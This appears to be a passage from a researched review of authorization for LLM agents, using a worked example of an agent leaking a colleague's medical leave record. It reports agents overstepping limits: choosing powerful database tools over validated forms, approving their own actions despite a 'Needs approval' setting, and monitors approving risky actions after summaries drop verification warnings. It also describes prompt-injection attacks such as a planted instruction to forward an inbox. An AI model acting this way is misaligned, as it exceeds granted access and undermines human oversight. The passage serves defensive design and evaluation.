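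Agents that work for hours also lose user instructions through compaction, in which a model replaces the earlier part of a session with a shorter version. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites one set of tests in which compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found that compaction kept information agents could reread from disk but dropped some rules they could not. An instruction given only in conversation, such as "don't share this outside the team", is one such rule.

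Models may also attend less to a rule as a session gets longer, even if the rule is still there. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from compaction, which deletes the rule. It proposes pinning constraints so that compaction cannot rewrite them. In the tests with the 17% figure, extracting and pinning constraints in a separate step preserved most of them.

### Why a warning to the monitor is unreliable

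As a remedy, Hu instructed the monitor to treat an action as authorised only if its authorisation had been verified, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. With this instruction, removing the "unverified" label no longer raised approval for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it raised approval even more than before for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B approved far fewer safe requests whose authorisation was marked as verified.

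The monitor has only the text it receives, which no longer shows where the claim came from. It must accept or reject the claim without that information, and models differ in which they do. Even a monitor that followed the instruction perfectly would rely on the word "verified", which an earlier agent could have added by mistake.

Monitors can still approve risky actions when a summary keeps the warning. When Hu used a better summariser, some wording about verification survived in 98% of cases, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. The summaries often said first that the action was authorised and mentioned only at the end that verification was unavailable. Putting the status in a separate data field did not reliably preserve it, because a model still had to copy the field. Qwen2.5-7B kept the field in more than 85% of summaries, but Llama-3.1-8B kept it in only 10%.

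Instructions seem to work better earlier, when a model is writing the memory and can still see the source. In one test, Zhan and colleagues required models to store the claim, and 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. The figure fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to record who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it.

Hu recommends that software carry the verification status separately, attached to the specific claim, but did not build such a system. Zhan and colleagues tested a similar idea. A model identified the message that best supported each memory, a fixed rule converted the sender's role into an authority label, and the system stored the label with the memory. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. The tasks came from airline, retail and telecom customer service, so the result may not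 transfer directly to staff records. The method still relies on a model to find the right message, and if the model picks the wrong one, the memory gets the wrong label.

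## Choosing the narrowest permissions for a task

Losing a limit in a handoff matters less if the agents never had much access. Under least privilege, the company agent would start with only the permissions needed to answer Priya's question, and the medical leave record would be out of reach. But Priya asked why the launch is late without naming any file, tool or field, so someone or something has to work out which permissions her question needs. If a language model does this, it can invent a permission, and the system will issue a valid access token for it that passes later checks.

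The translation is difficult partly because OAuth scopes are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope specifies a type of operation, not the data involved. A scope can therefore let an agent read leave records but can't limit it to one colleague's return date.

The right set of permissions also depends on how the agent plans to do the task. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to reach a goal one way doesn't necessarily cover another way. To answer Priya, the agent could use the project tracker alone, check the testing lead's calendar, or open the leave record. Surapani and colleagues add that least privilege should limit not only the list of tools but also which records a call may name, how much of the result the model receives, and what a second agent may inherit.

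### Matching scopes to the request

In an ordinary OAuth exchange, the server that issues tokens sees only the scopes an agent asks for. It grants any scope on the agent's allowed list, even one that has nothing to do with the task. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, propose that the server should also read the original request:

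1. A trusted proxy, which is ordinary software between the user and the agent, records the request and passes it on.
2. The agent decides which tools it wants and asks for the matching scopes through the proxy.
3. The server compares each scope with the recorded request.
4. It issues a token for the scopes that fit, and the permissions end with the task.

They tried two ways of making the comparison. In one, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task, and software measures how closely each real tool's description matches it. The server approves the requested tool only if it is the closest match and the match is close enough. In the other, a model reads the task and the requested tool's description and classifies the tool as suitable or not.

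El Helou and colleagues tested both with ASTRA, a dataset they built from 12 public tool servers. GPT-4o wrote tasks that needed one, two or three tools without naming them, and the researchers paired the tasks with needed and unneeded tools. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it judged the tools directly.

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Needed tools approved | Unneeded tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|
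| 1 | 96% | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 10% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. It assumes equal numbers of needed and unneeded tools, which is consistent with the accuracy figures. On single-tool tasks, the description-based method approved almost no unneeded tools, but it rejected 45% of the needed ones.

The more tools a task needs, the more likely the model is to reject at least one of them. If the model approves each of three needed tools 57% of the time, and its errors are independent, it approves all three in 19% of tasks (0.57³). The other 81% would lack at least one tool, close to the 78% that El Helou and colleagues report. On a second dataset, the model approved 86% of needed tools even when there were three, but those tasks mostly spelled out their steps, which Priya's question doesn't do.

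A more basic problem for leaks between colleagues is that the model checks whether a tool suits the task, not whether the requester may see what the tool returns. A tool that reads leave records suits Priya's question well because the record explains the delay, so even a perfect matcher might approve it. The token should cover only scopes that the task needs and that Priya also holds. El Helou and colleagues allow existing policies to constrain the match, but their experiments did not test this.

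*CAPMAS* (2026) replaces the large model with a small one trained on a company's own list of tools. The small model picked exactly the right set of privileges about 91% of the time, choosing at most 10 of 3,176 tools. It took 17 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every request. However, the tasks were synthetic, and the 91% figure does not show whether the incorrect sets were too wide or too narrow.

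### Solving for the cheapest sufficient set

A program can also calculate the set of permissions without asking a model. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the service's official documentation and the agent's plan. The documentation lists the scopes that authorise each method (a single operation, such as reading a calendar entry), and the plan lists the methods the agent would call.

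MiniScope first orders the scopes by containment, so scope B is broader than scope A if it allows everything A allows and more. Scope names don't reliably show which scope is broader. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it authorises fewer methods.

Many methods also accept several scopes, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar. Picking the narrowest scope for each method separately can therefore give a wider total than necessary, because one scope may cover several planned calls. MiniScope instead considers the whole plan at once, as an integer program. Let x(v) be 1 if the program selects scope v and 0 if it does not, and let cost(v) be the number of methods that v authorises. The program minimises

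Σ cost(v) · x(v), summed over all scopes,

on the condition that, for every call in the plan,

Σ x(v) ≥ 1, summed over the scopes that authorise that call.

The condition ensures that at least one selected scope covers each call. If the user has already granted some scopes, the program fixes their x(v) at 1 and finds the narrowest set of scopes to add, which MiniScope then asks the user to approve. The solver and the later permission checks added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

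### Priya's question as an example

Suppose the company's office software has the five scopes below, with made-up costs. The agent plans one call to read the launch's tasks and another to check whether the testing lead is available.

| Scope | What it allows | Cost | Does Priya hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tracker | Read project tasks | 6 | Yes |
| Manage tracker | Read, edit and delete project tasks | 20 | No |
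| Read calendars | Check availability, read calendar entries | 9 | Yes |
| Read leave | Check availability, read leave records | 4 | No |
| Read everything | Read all data in the software | 60 | No |

"Read tracker" and "Read leave" together cover both calls at a cost of 10, compared with 15 for "Read tracker" and "Read calendars" and 60 for "Read everything". The cost depends on how many methods the permissions authorise, not on how sensitive the data is. The solver therefore chooses the pair that includes "Read leave", even though one of that permission's few methods returns medical details.

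Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute their own costs, so the company could give "Read leave" a very high one. But the solver would still select that scope if no other scope covered a call. It is safer to run the solver only on scopes that Priya holds. The solver then selects the pair with a cost of 15, which lets the agent learn that the testing lead is away but not why.

If the agent added a third call, to read the leave record itself, the original program would return the narrowest set for that plan, which would include "Read leave". The program minimizes permissions only for the plan it is given, so it doesn't remove an invented permission that the plan includes. If the company had first removed the scopes Priya lacks, no set would cover the third call, and the agent would have to stop or plan again.

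MiniScope was designed for people who connect an agent to their own accounts, so a company that runs an agent on a shared service account has to remove scopes itself.

### When a model writes the set

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well language models do the solver's job. They gave five models the plan and the list of scopes for each method, and told them to follow least privilege. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B, matched it 20% to 34% of the time.

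The three stronger models usually chose enough permissions to do the task, so most of their errors were permission sets that were broader than needed. When plans covered several applications, GPT-5's sets authorised 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Qwen3's authorised 2.19 times as many. The models had the most difficulty with nested scopes. For Google's services, the mismatch rate could exceed 40% even when the plan had a single call. Dropbox's scopes do not overlap in this way, and they caused few errors or none.

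These models already had the plan and only had to look up the scopes. A model that starts from Priya's question has a harder job, because it also has to guess which data the answer requires.

People also request too many permissions. Zhu and colleagues ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails, although the product only had features for reading them.

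Training may help models write narrower permission sets. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that divides the work on a land-boundary dispute among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. After training, the main agent gave them fewer tools and narrower access to files than the untrained version did, and still completed the task. This is a single illustrative case, so it does not show how often a trained model still grants too much.

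### Tasks with more than one smallest set

In the example, "Read calendars" and "Read leave" each allow something the other does not, so containment alone can't determine which is smaller. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) measured how often this happens in the permission catalogues that Google and Microsoft publish. Xu calls a set of permissions minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. A task can have several minimal sets.

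Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in each catalogue. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had no single smallest set of permissions. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. Real agents may work on a different mix of tasks, so the rates in a typical office could differ.

Minimal sets of permissions for the same task can differ a great deal. An agent that needs to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two minimal scopes. One authorises 286 methods across 10 services, 144 of which make changes. The other authorises 565 methods across 27 services, but only 61 make changes. MiniScope's cost function would select the first. A company worried about leaks might also choose the first because it reaches fewer services, but a company worried about damaged data would prefer the second.

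This also affects the scores of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, because some permission sets they counted as too wide may have been minimal by another measure. That can't explain most of the errors on tasks in Google's services, where few tasks have competing minimal sets.

Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but alternative permissions often have the same rating. For example, two permissions that can each list and create certain access grants are both rated 4, although one reaches 11 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 355.

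Xu then gave six models lists that mixed minimal permission sets with larger ones and asked them to choose the set that granted the least extra authority. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, how many of those operations make changes, the number of services, and whether the set includes administrative powers. A test that checks only whether the chosen set was minimal would miss nearly all of these poor choices.

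### Choosing a powerful tool when a lesser one would do

An agent with more permissions than a task requires may still use only the ones it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. The agent can complete each task with any of six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel form, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the database and bypass those checks. The ordinary tools return temporary errors at first, such as a lost connection.

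The agent is allowed to use all six tools, so it does not invent a permission when it chooses a powerful one. The benchmark tests whether a company can give an agent wide access and trust it to use little of it. Six of the eleven models tested clearly could not be trusted this way, since they used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of tasks. In the tasks where the powerful tools exposed unnecessary data, the rate was 54.5% for Qwen3-8B, 10.1% for GPT-5.2 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

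Failures with ordinary tools strongly affected GPT-5.2's choices. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the benchmark on eight models and found that its main score misses many uses of powerful tools. The score does not count the use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though every ordinary tool works on the second attempt, so they also counted every use. They then added an instruction to follow least privilege and labeled each tool with how powerful it was. Each cell below gives the rate before and after these additions.

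| Model | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, tried all three ordinary tools and then often used a powerful one. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the agent to retry at the same level of privilege. Claude completed few tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which is inconvenient for the user but exposes nothing.

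General safety training did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted least privilege reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%, but such training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model trained on other tasks did no better on ToolPrivBench than before (45.0% against 45.2%). Adding a reminder about privilege to the trained model's prompt lowered the rate to 37.9%. It is more reliable to leave out any powerful tool that the task doesn't need.

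### What agents ask people to approve

Many systems leave the final decision to a person. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most of the commercial agents often asked for approval. When they did not, they tended either to have a language model approve actions or to have no check at all.

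ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. It created an email draft this way in one case, and when asked why, it said it had inferred permission from the prompt. If that explanation is accurate, the agent acted on its own guess instead of getting the user's confirmation, as the setting was supposed to require.

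Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that when people are asked for permission too often, they start to ignore warnings and grant too much. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, someone who made 20 requests a day would see about 4 to 12 prompts a day.

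An "always allow" button reduces the number of prompts, but the permission stays in place for later tasks that don't need it. It can also be hard to revoke. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not revoke access to a folder within the app, and old sessions kept that access. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Inside a company, the prompt may also go to the wrong person. MiniScope treats the user's decision as final, which makes sense for someone's own email. But Priya can't authorise the agent to give her access to leave records she has no right to see. That request has to go to someone in human resources with the authority to approve it. Software should also send the request before the agent acts, since agents in AuthorizationBench often consulted the user only after overstepping.

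### What an approval should say

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if the agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. The second condition comes from European payment rules, under which a customer's security code is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

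For Priya's question, trusted software would write the approval request from the agent's pending call. It might ask a human resources manager to approve sending the testing lead's expected return date to Priya alone, once, before five o'clock today. That approval would not cover the reason for the absence, a post in the launch team's channel or the same question next week. If the request were worded only as "Allow access to leave records?", approving it could allow all three.

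The agent shouldn't write the request, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably describe it wrongly too. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with deliberately misleading descriptions. In one example, a user asked an agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent secretly copied in an outside address. All fifteen language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a summary that trusted software had made from the actual call.

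The models caught 98% of all the attacks tested, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment does not show how carefully a busy manager would read the same summary. With a simulated human approver, an agent that sent many requests still got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time.

More detail can make that problem worse. Xu suggests showing approvers the alternative permission sets, so the manager could see that a calendar check might answer Priya's question, but Zhu and colleagues warn that people asked to approve every resource in detail may stop reading. A company could reserve detailed requests for disclosures beyond the requester's own permissions and handle routine access with fixed rules. But an approval step has no effect on actions the rules already allow. If the rules let the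 service account read leave records for anyone who asks, the agent will open the testing lead's record without sending the manager a request.

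## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A company can prevent this by checking each request against Priya's own permissions, whichever account the agent uses. An enforcement point, which is ordinary software between the agent and a resource, checks each request and allows or blocks it under a fixed policy. The agent may propose any tool call, but only the enforcement point can forward it to the personnel system. The decision depends only on who is asking and what the policy allows, so a permission invented by the model does not give access to the records.

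This design treats the agent as untrusted even if no one suspects it of malice. Sharma and Grossman point out that access control handles accidental and malicious overreach the same way because it can't distinguish them. A rule in a prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", doesn't provide this protection because the model may ignore it, as Muruaga argues in *Bounded Agents* (2026). The system also has to check permissions on every call. Surapani and colleagues base this requirement on the classic principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks each access when it occurs instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

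### Priya's request at the enforcement point

With an enforcement point in place, Priya's question about the late launch would go like this:

1. Priya logs in. The company's login system authenticates her and issues a signed token that identifies her as the requester. The enforcement point keeps the token, so the model can neither write nor change it.
2. The agent proposes a call to read the project tracker. The enforcement point takes Priya's identity from the token, finds that project coordinators may read the tracker, and forwards the call.
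3. The agent proposes a call to read the testing lead's leave record. It adds that Priya is covering for human resources.
4. The enforcement point checks that the token is genuine and still valid. It then translates the call into a resource (the testing lead's leave record) and an action (read). It disregards the agent's remark about human resources.
5. It looks up the policy. Only human resources staff may read leave records, and Priya does not hold that role.
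6. It refuses the call, logs the refusal and returns an error to the agent.

The medical record never enters the model's input, so the model can't repeat it. The agent can still tell Priya that testing stopped three weeks ago and suggest that she ask the testing lead's manager. The same call would succeed only if an administrator had given her the human resources role.

The enforcement point should refuse a call if it can't reach the policy or verify the token. Muruaga's version also refuses a call when it can't write to the log, so that no action goes unrecorded. Muruaga also keeps the personnel system's own permission checks. Without them, a company that runs its agent on a service account with broad access would depend entirely on the enforcement point, because the personnel system would accept anything that account sent.

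### Why an OAuth scope is too coarse

Many agents reach company systems with OAuth tokens. A token's scope is too coarse for the decision in step 5 if it permits an operation without specifying the object, amount or recipient. In an example from *Beyond OAuth*, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, and once the user agrees, the token works for any amount and any recipient. Similarly, a scope for sending messages covers both a post in the launch channel and a private reply to Priya.

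Narrower scopes help only up to a point. A scope for transfers of up to $500 still allows any recipient, and a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient would be unmanageable. Some values also aren't known when the user gives consent. If the task is to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the agent has to look up the balance first. A token's contents are also fixed once a server issues it, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) note in *Overlaying Governance*, so they can't reflect later changes.

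Three extensions of OAuth address parts of the problem. Rich Authorization Requests, defined in RFC 9396, let a program request something specific, such as a payment of $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* objects that every value must be known when the server gives permission, so a task with many steps needs a separate approval for each. The objection is weaker inside a company, where a policy can decide most requests without asking anyone. An agent could, for example, request access to the testing lead's calendar for the next month. But the extension only makes the request precise, and the company still needs a policy to determine whether Priya may have what the agent requests.

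Token exchange lets a service swap one token for another that records who is acting for whom. When the assistant passes Priya's question to the human resources agent, the new token can identify Priya as the user and list the agents acting for her. The personnel system can then check her permissions, even though another agent made the call. Muruaga objects that recording a chain of agents does not narrow their authority. The standard does not calculate a smaller scope at each handoff or account for what an agent has already done.

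Resource indicators tie a token to a particular server, according to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026). A token for the project tracker would then not work on the personnel system.

### What the Model Context Protocol adds

The Model Context Protocol, the standard for linking models to tools, added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In November 2025, it added incremental scope consent, which lets a program request a further scope when a task turns out to need it. Programs therefore have less reason to request every scope at the start, but somebody with the right authority still has to approve each addition.

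The latest version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the protocol's official blog lists "authorization hardening" among its changes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the removal of sessions. A server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. An enforcement point should not accept this handle as proof of identity, because the agent supplies it. If its decisions depend on earlier calls, the enforcement point also has to keep its own record of them.

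These rules don't make scopes any finer. Ibrahim and Li explain that OAuth 2.1 protects token exchange better and makes it easier to add new programs, but leaves delegation and scopes unchanged. A company that adopts the protocol gets a standard way to present tokens but must supply the detailed policy itself.

### Permissions for particular records

AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, attaches permissions to resources. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. For example, a calendar might be divided into years, months and days. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application uses the call's arguments to determine which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent already has from the required ones and allows the call only if none remain.

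In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or create an event on 29 June. It needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the user's credit card. The same permissions apply to agents that work through a web browser, where AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent isn't allowed to see. But AC4A doesn't hide page elements that nobody has linked to a resource, so an agent could see a salary column that an administrator forgot to link.

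In Priya's case, the company could make availability and medical reasons separate branches of each employee's record. The agent could then check whether the testing lead is away without retrieving the reason. This works only if some tool returns availability alone. If the only call returns the whole record, Priya's permission covers just part of what the call needs, and AC4A refuses the entire call.

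AC4A guarantees only that it enforces the permissions it receives, and only if the application's function is correct. If the function lists only January's events for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A will let the extra two weeks through. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these functions the system's biggest practical limitation. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent given permission to change one event could later use it to delete another on the same day.

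AC4A has an optional mode that would defeat AC4A's purpose in a company. When AC4A refuses a call in this mode, a language model infers the missing permission and installs it automatically, so a permission the model invented would take effect. Sharma and Grossman describe the mode as insecure and suitable only for experiments or for settings where a log is enough protection.

The AC4A paper reports two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and the flight booking, but gives no figures for attacks blocked, tasks completed or time added. The case studies show that permissions this detailed can work with real services such as Outlook Calendar and Expedia, but not how much ordinary work the permissions would interrupt.

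### When a model writes the policy

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the first permission policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task. Each rule specifies a tool and its permitted arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

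A solver, which is a program that checks logical conditions, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that P allows. The change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A policy that adds even one call needs approval, including when it removes others.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in one of her emails. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Completing the list requires sending Alice a Slack message that summarizes her recent emails, so the model proposes allowing three more tools, and Progent requests approval. Once the agent finds Alice's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to her. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. To obey it,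 the agent would need a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On Agent Security Bench, a similar benchmark, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

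In both tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not have been interrupted often.

The solver can't tell whether the first policy was right. In Priya's case, the model might treat leave records as relevant to a late launch and allow the agent to read them from the start. Progent would then enforce that policy and let the agent read the medical record. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign, but Priya has no right to the record even though her request is benign.

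A company can prevent this with fixed rules that people write, which Progent calls generic policies. They apply first, and no policy written by the model can override them. If the company forbids leave lookups when the authenticated requester is outside human resources, the model can only narrow what Priya is allowed to do. The model then helps limit the agent to its task without deciding who is entitled to what.

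### Checking each call against the task

PAuth, the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth*, goes further and checks whether the user's task requires exactly this action. The user signs the text of the task, and every server involved receives a copy. A language model on each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then uses the program to determine which calls that server should expect.

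For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if that balance is over $1,000. Chase's server determines that it should receive one transfer to Citi, for a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is over $1,000. If the balance is $1,200, the server accepts a $300 transfer to Citi and rejects any other amount or recipient.

Chase also needs evidence that the balance is genuine, since the agent could make one up. Citi therefore returns the balance in a signed envelope that also records the request that produced it. The agent can pass the envelope to Chase but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

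The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 wrong calls. It stopped all the wrong calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth allowed 71 of the tasks as originally worded. The other 29 lacked details or referred to other documents, so PAuth required user approval for some of their calls. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, it allowed all 100. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and this cost recurs for each server. The later checks cost almost nothing.

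Priya's question is as vague as those 29 tasks, and making it precise would not settle what she is entitled to see. If she asked the agent to open the testing lead's leave record and tell her the reason for the leave, PAuth would accept the action because the task calls for exactly that. *Beyond OAuth* leaves limits on what users may access to a separate access control system.

PAuth also prompts the user to approve any call it stops, but as with MiniScope, Priya is the wrong person to ask. A company could use PAuth to keep an agent to its task, but only alongside a check on the requester's permissions. The company would also have to accept that each server receives the full text of the task, which might mention a confidential merger.

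### Rules about where information has been

Under mandatory access control, administrators set rules centrally, and data owners and users can't relax them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent. Administrators label each tool by whether it returns personal data, whether its content comes from outside, and how much harm its actions could do. SEAgent records the paths information takes between tools and agents, and its rules can forbid specific paths.

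One of its rules stops an agent from using an email tool after reading highly sensitive personal data, even if the agent is allowed to do each separately. A company could write a similar rule for the case where the human resources manager asks about the testing lead in the launch channel. The rule would stop the agent from posting there once it had read the leave record.

SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.1% succeeded without it. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked none that used one or two tools and 5.1% of those that used more. It blocked two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled an unverified source. Policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

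Despite these results, SEAgent alone is a poor defence against invented permissions. It allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks such actions. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents overstep only when malicious input leads them to, but in AuthorizationBench agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under planted instructions. SEAgent is better suited to a system that already blocks unauthorised calls, where it can add rules about combinations of actions.

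### Narrowing authority along a chain

When several agents handle Priya's question, the enforcement point must determine what each agent may do on her behalf. EAIR's repaired handoff sent the specialist a correct list of permitted fields but relied on the model to follow it. In Muruaga's design, trusted software calculates a new scope at each handoff and checks every call against it.

A scope has four parts:

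S = (R, A, D, X).

R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that the agent may not combine in one session. When work passes to another agent, the software combines the current scope with the scope of that agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The new agent may use only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it has to obey the prohibitions from both.

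In the example below, the assistant passes Priya's question to the human resources agent without adding limits of its own. The last column shows the number of combinations of resource, action and data class, which is the product of the sizes of the first three sets.

| Scope | Resources (R) | Actions (A) | Data (D) | Forbidden pairs (X) | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's session | tracker, calendars, messages | read, edit, send | public, internal | edit + send | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
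| Human resources agent's role | calendars, leave records, messages | read, send | public, internal, medical | read + send | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| Combined | calendars, messages | read, send | public, internal | edit + send, read + send | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

The combined scope excludes leave records and medical data because Priya has no access to them. It excludes the tracker and editing because the human resources agent's role does not include them. The agent may read a calendar or send a message, but not both in the same session.

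Suppose the human resources agent passes part of the work to a third agent, whose role allows it to read calendars containing internal or medical data. The new scope contains one resource, one action and one data class (internal), so the number of combinations falls from 8 to 1. Medical data stays excluded, even though the third agent's role includes it.

Authority can't grow along the chain. Everything in R₁ ∩ R₂ was already in R₁, the same is true of actions and data, and the union keeps every existing prohibition. Any call that the new scope allows was therefore allowed before the handoff, and the same is true of each later handoff. Authority can stay the same if the next agent's role is at least as wide.

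Muruaga proves a similar result for budgets, such as a limit on irreversible actions. What earlier agents have used still counts towards the limit, so handing work to another agent does not reset it. The rule about forbidden pairs has one exception. If the person who starts a session declares a purpose that requires both actions in a pair, the software lifts that prohibition before the session begins. No agent can change the declaration afterwards.

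This method would have stopped the human resources agent from reading the testing lead's leave record on Priya's behalf, but it can also block useful work. The company might be willing to let her know when the testing lead will return. If that date is stored only in the leave record, the agent can't look it up for her. The company would have to make the date available as a separate resource that she may read.

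Muruaga measured the system's effect on ordinary work by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo tests, each pairing a task with a planted attack. Task success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved such actions. The check took no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, excluding model and network time.

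For the security test, Muruaga inserted the forbidden call directly into the agent's work, so the result did not depend on whether an attack fooled the model. This makes the test more relevant to invented permissions than most attack benchmarks, since the enforcement point would treat the call the same way if an agent had made it by mistake. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the kind of task, and in none with it. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and other unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

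### What an enforcement point cannot prevent

An enforcement point applies its policy reliably even when the policy is bad. Four of the 18 attacks that got through in Muruaga's test deleted files after reading them. They weren't blocked because nobody had listed reading and deleting as a forbidden pair. In a separate test on InjecAgent, another set of planted attacks, the full list of forbidden pairs blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

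*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, provides another example. In one run, an agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, and the written policy did not forbid it. Oversharing causes the same problem, because the enforcement point would correctly let Priya read an overshared leave record.

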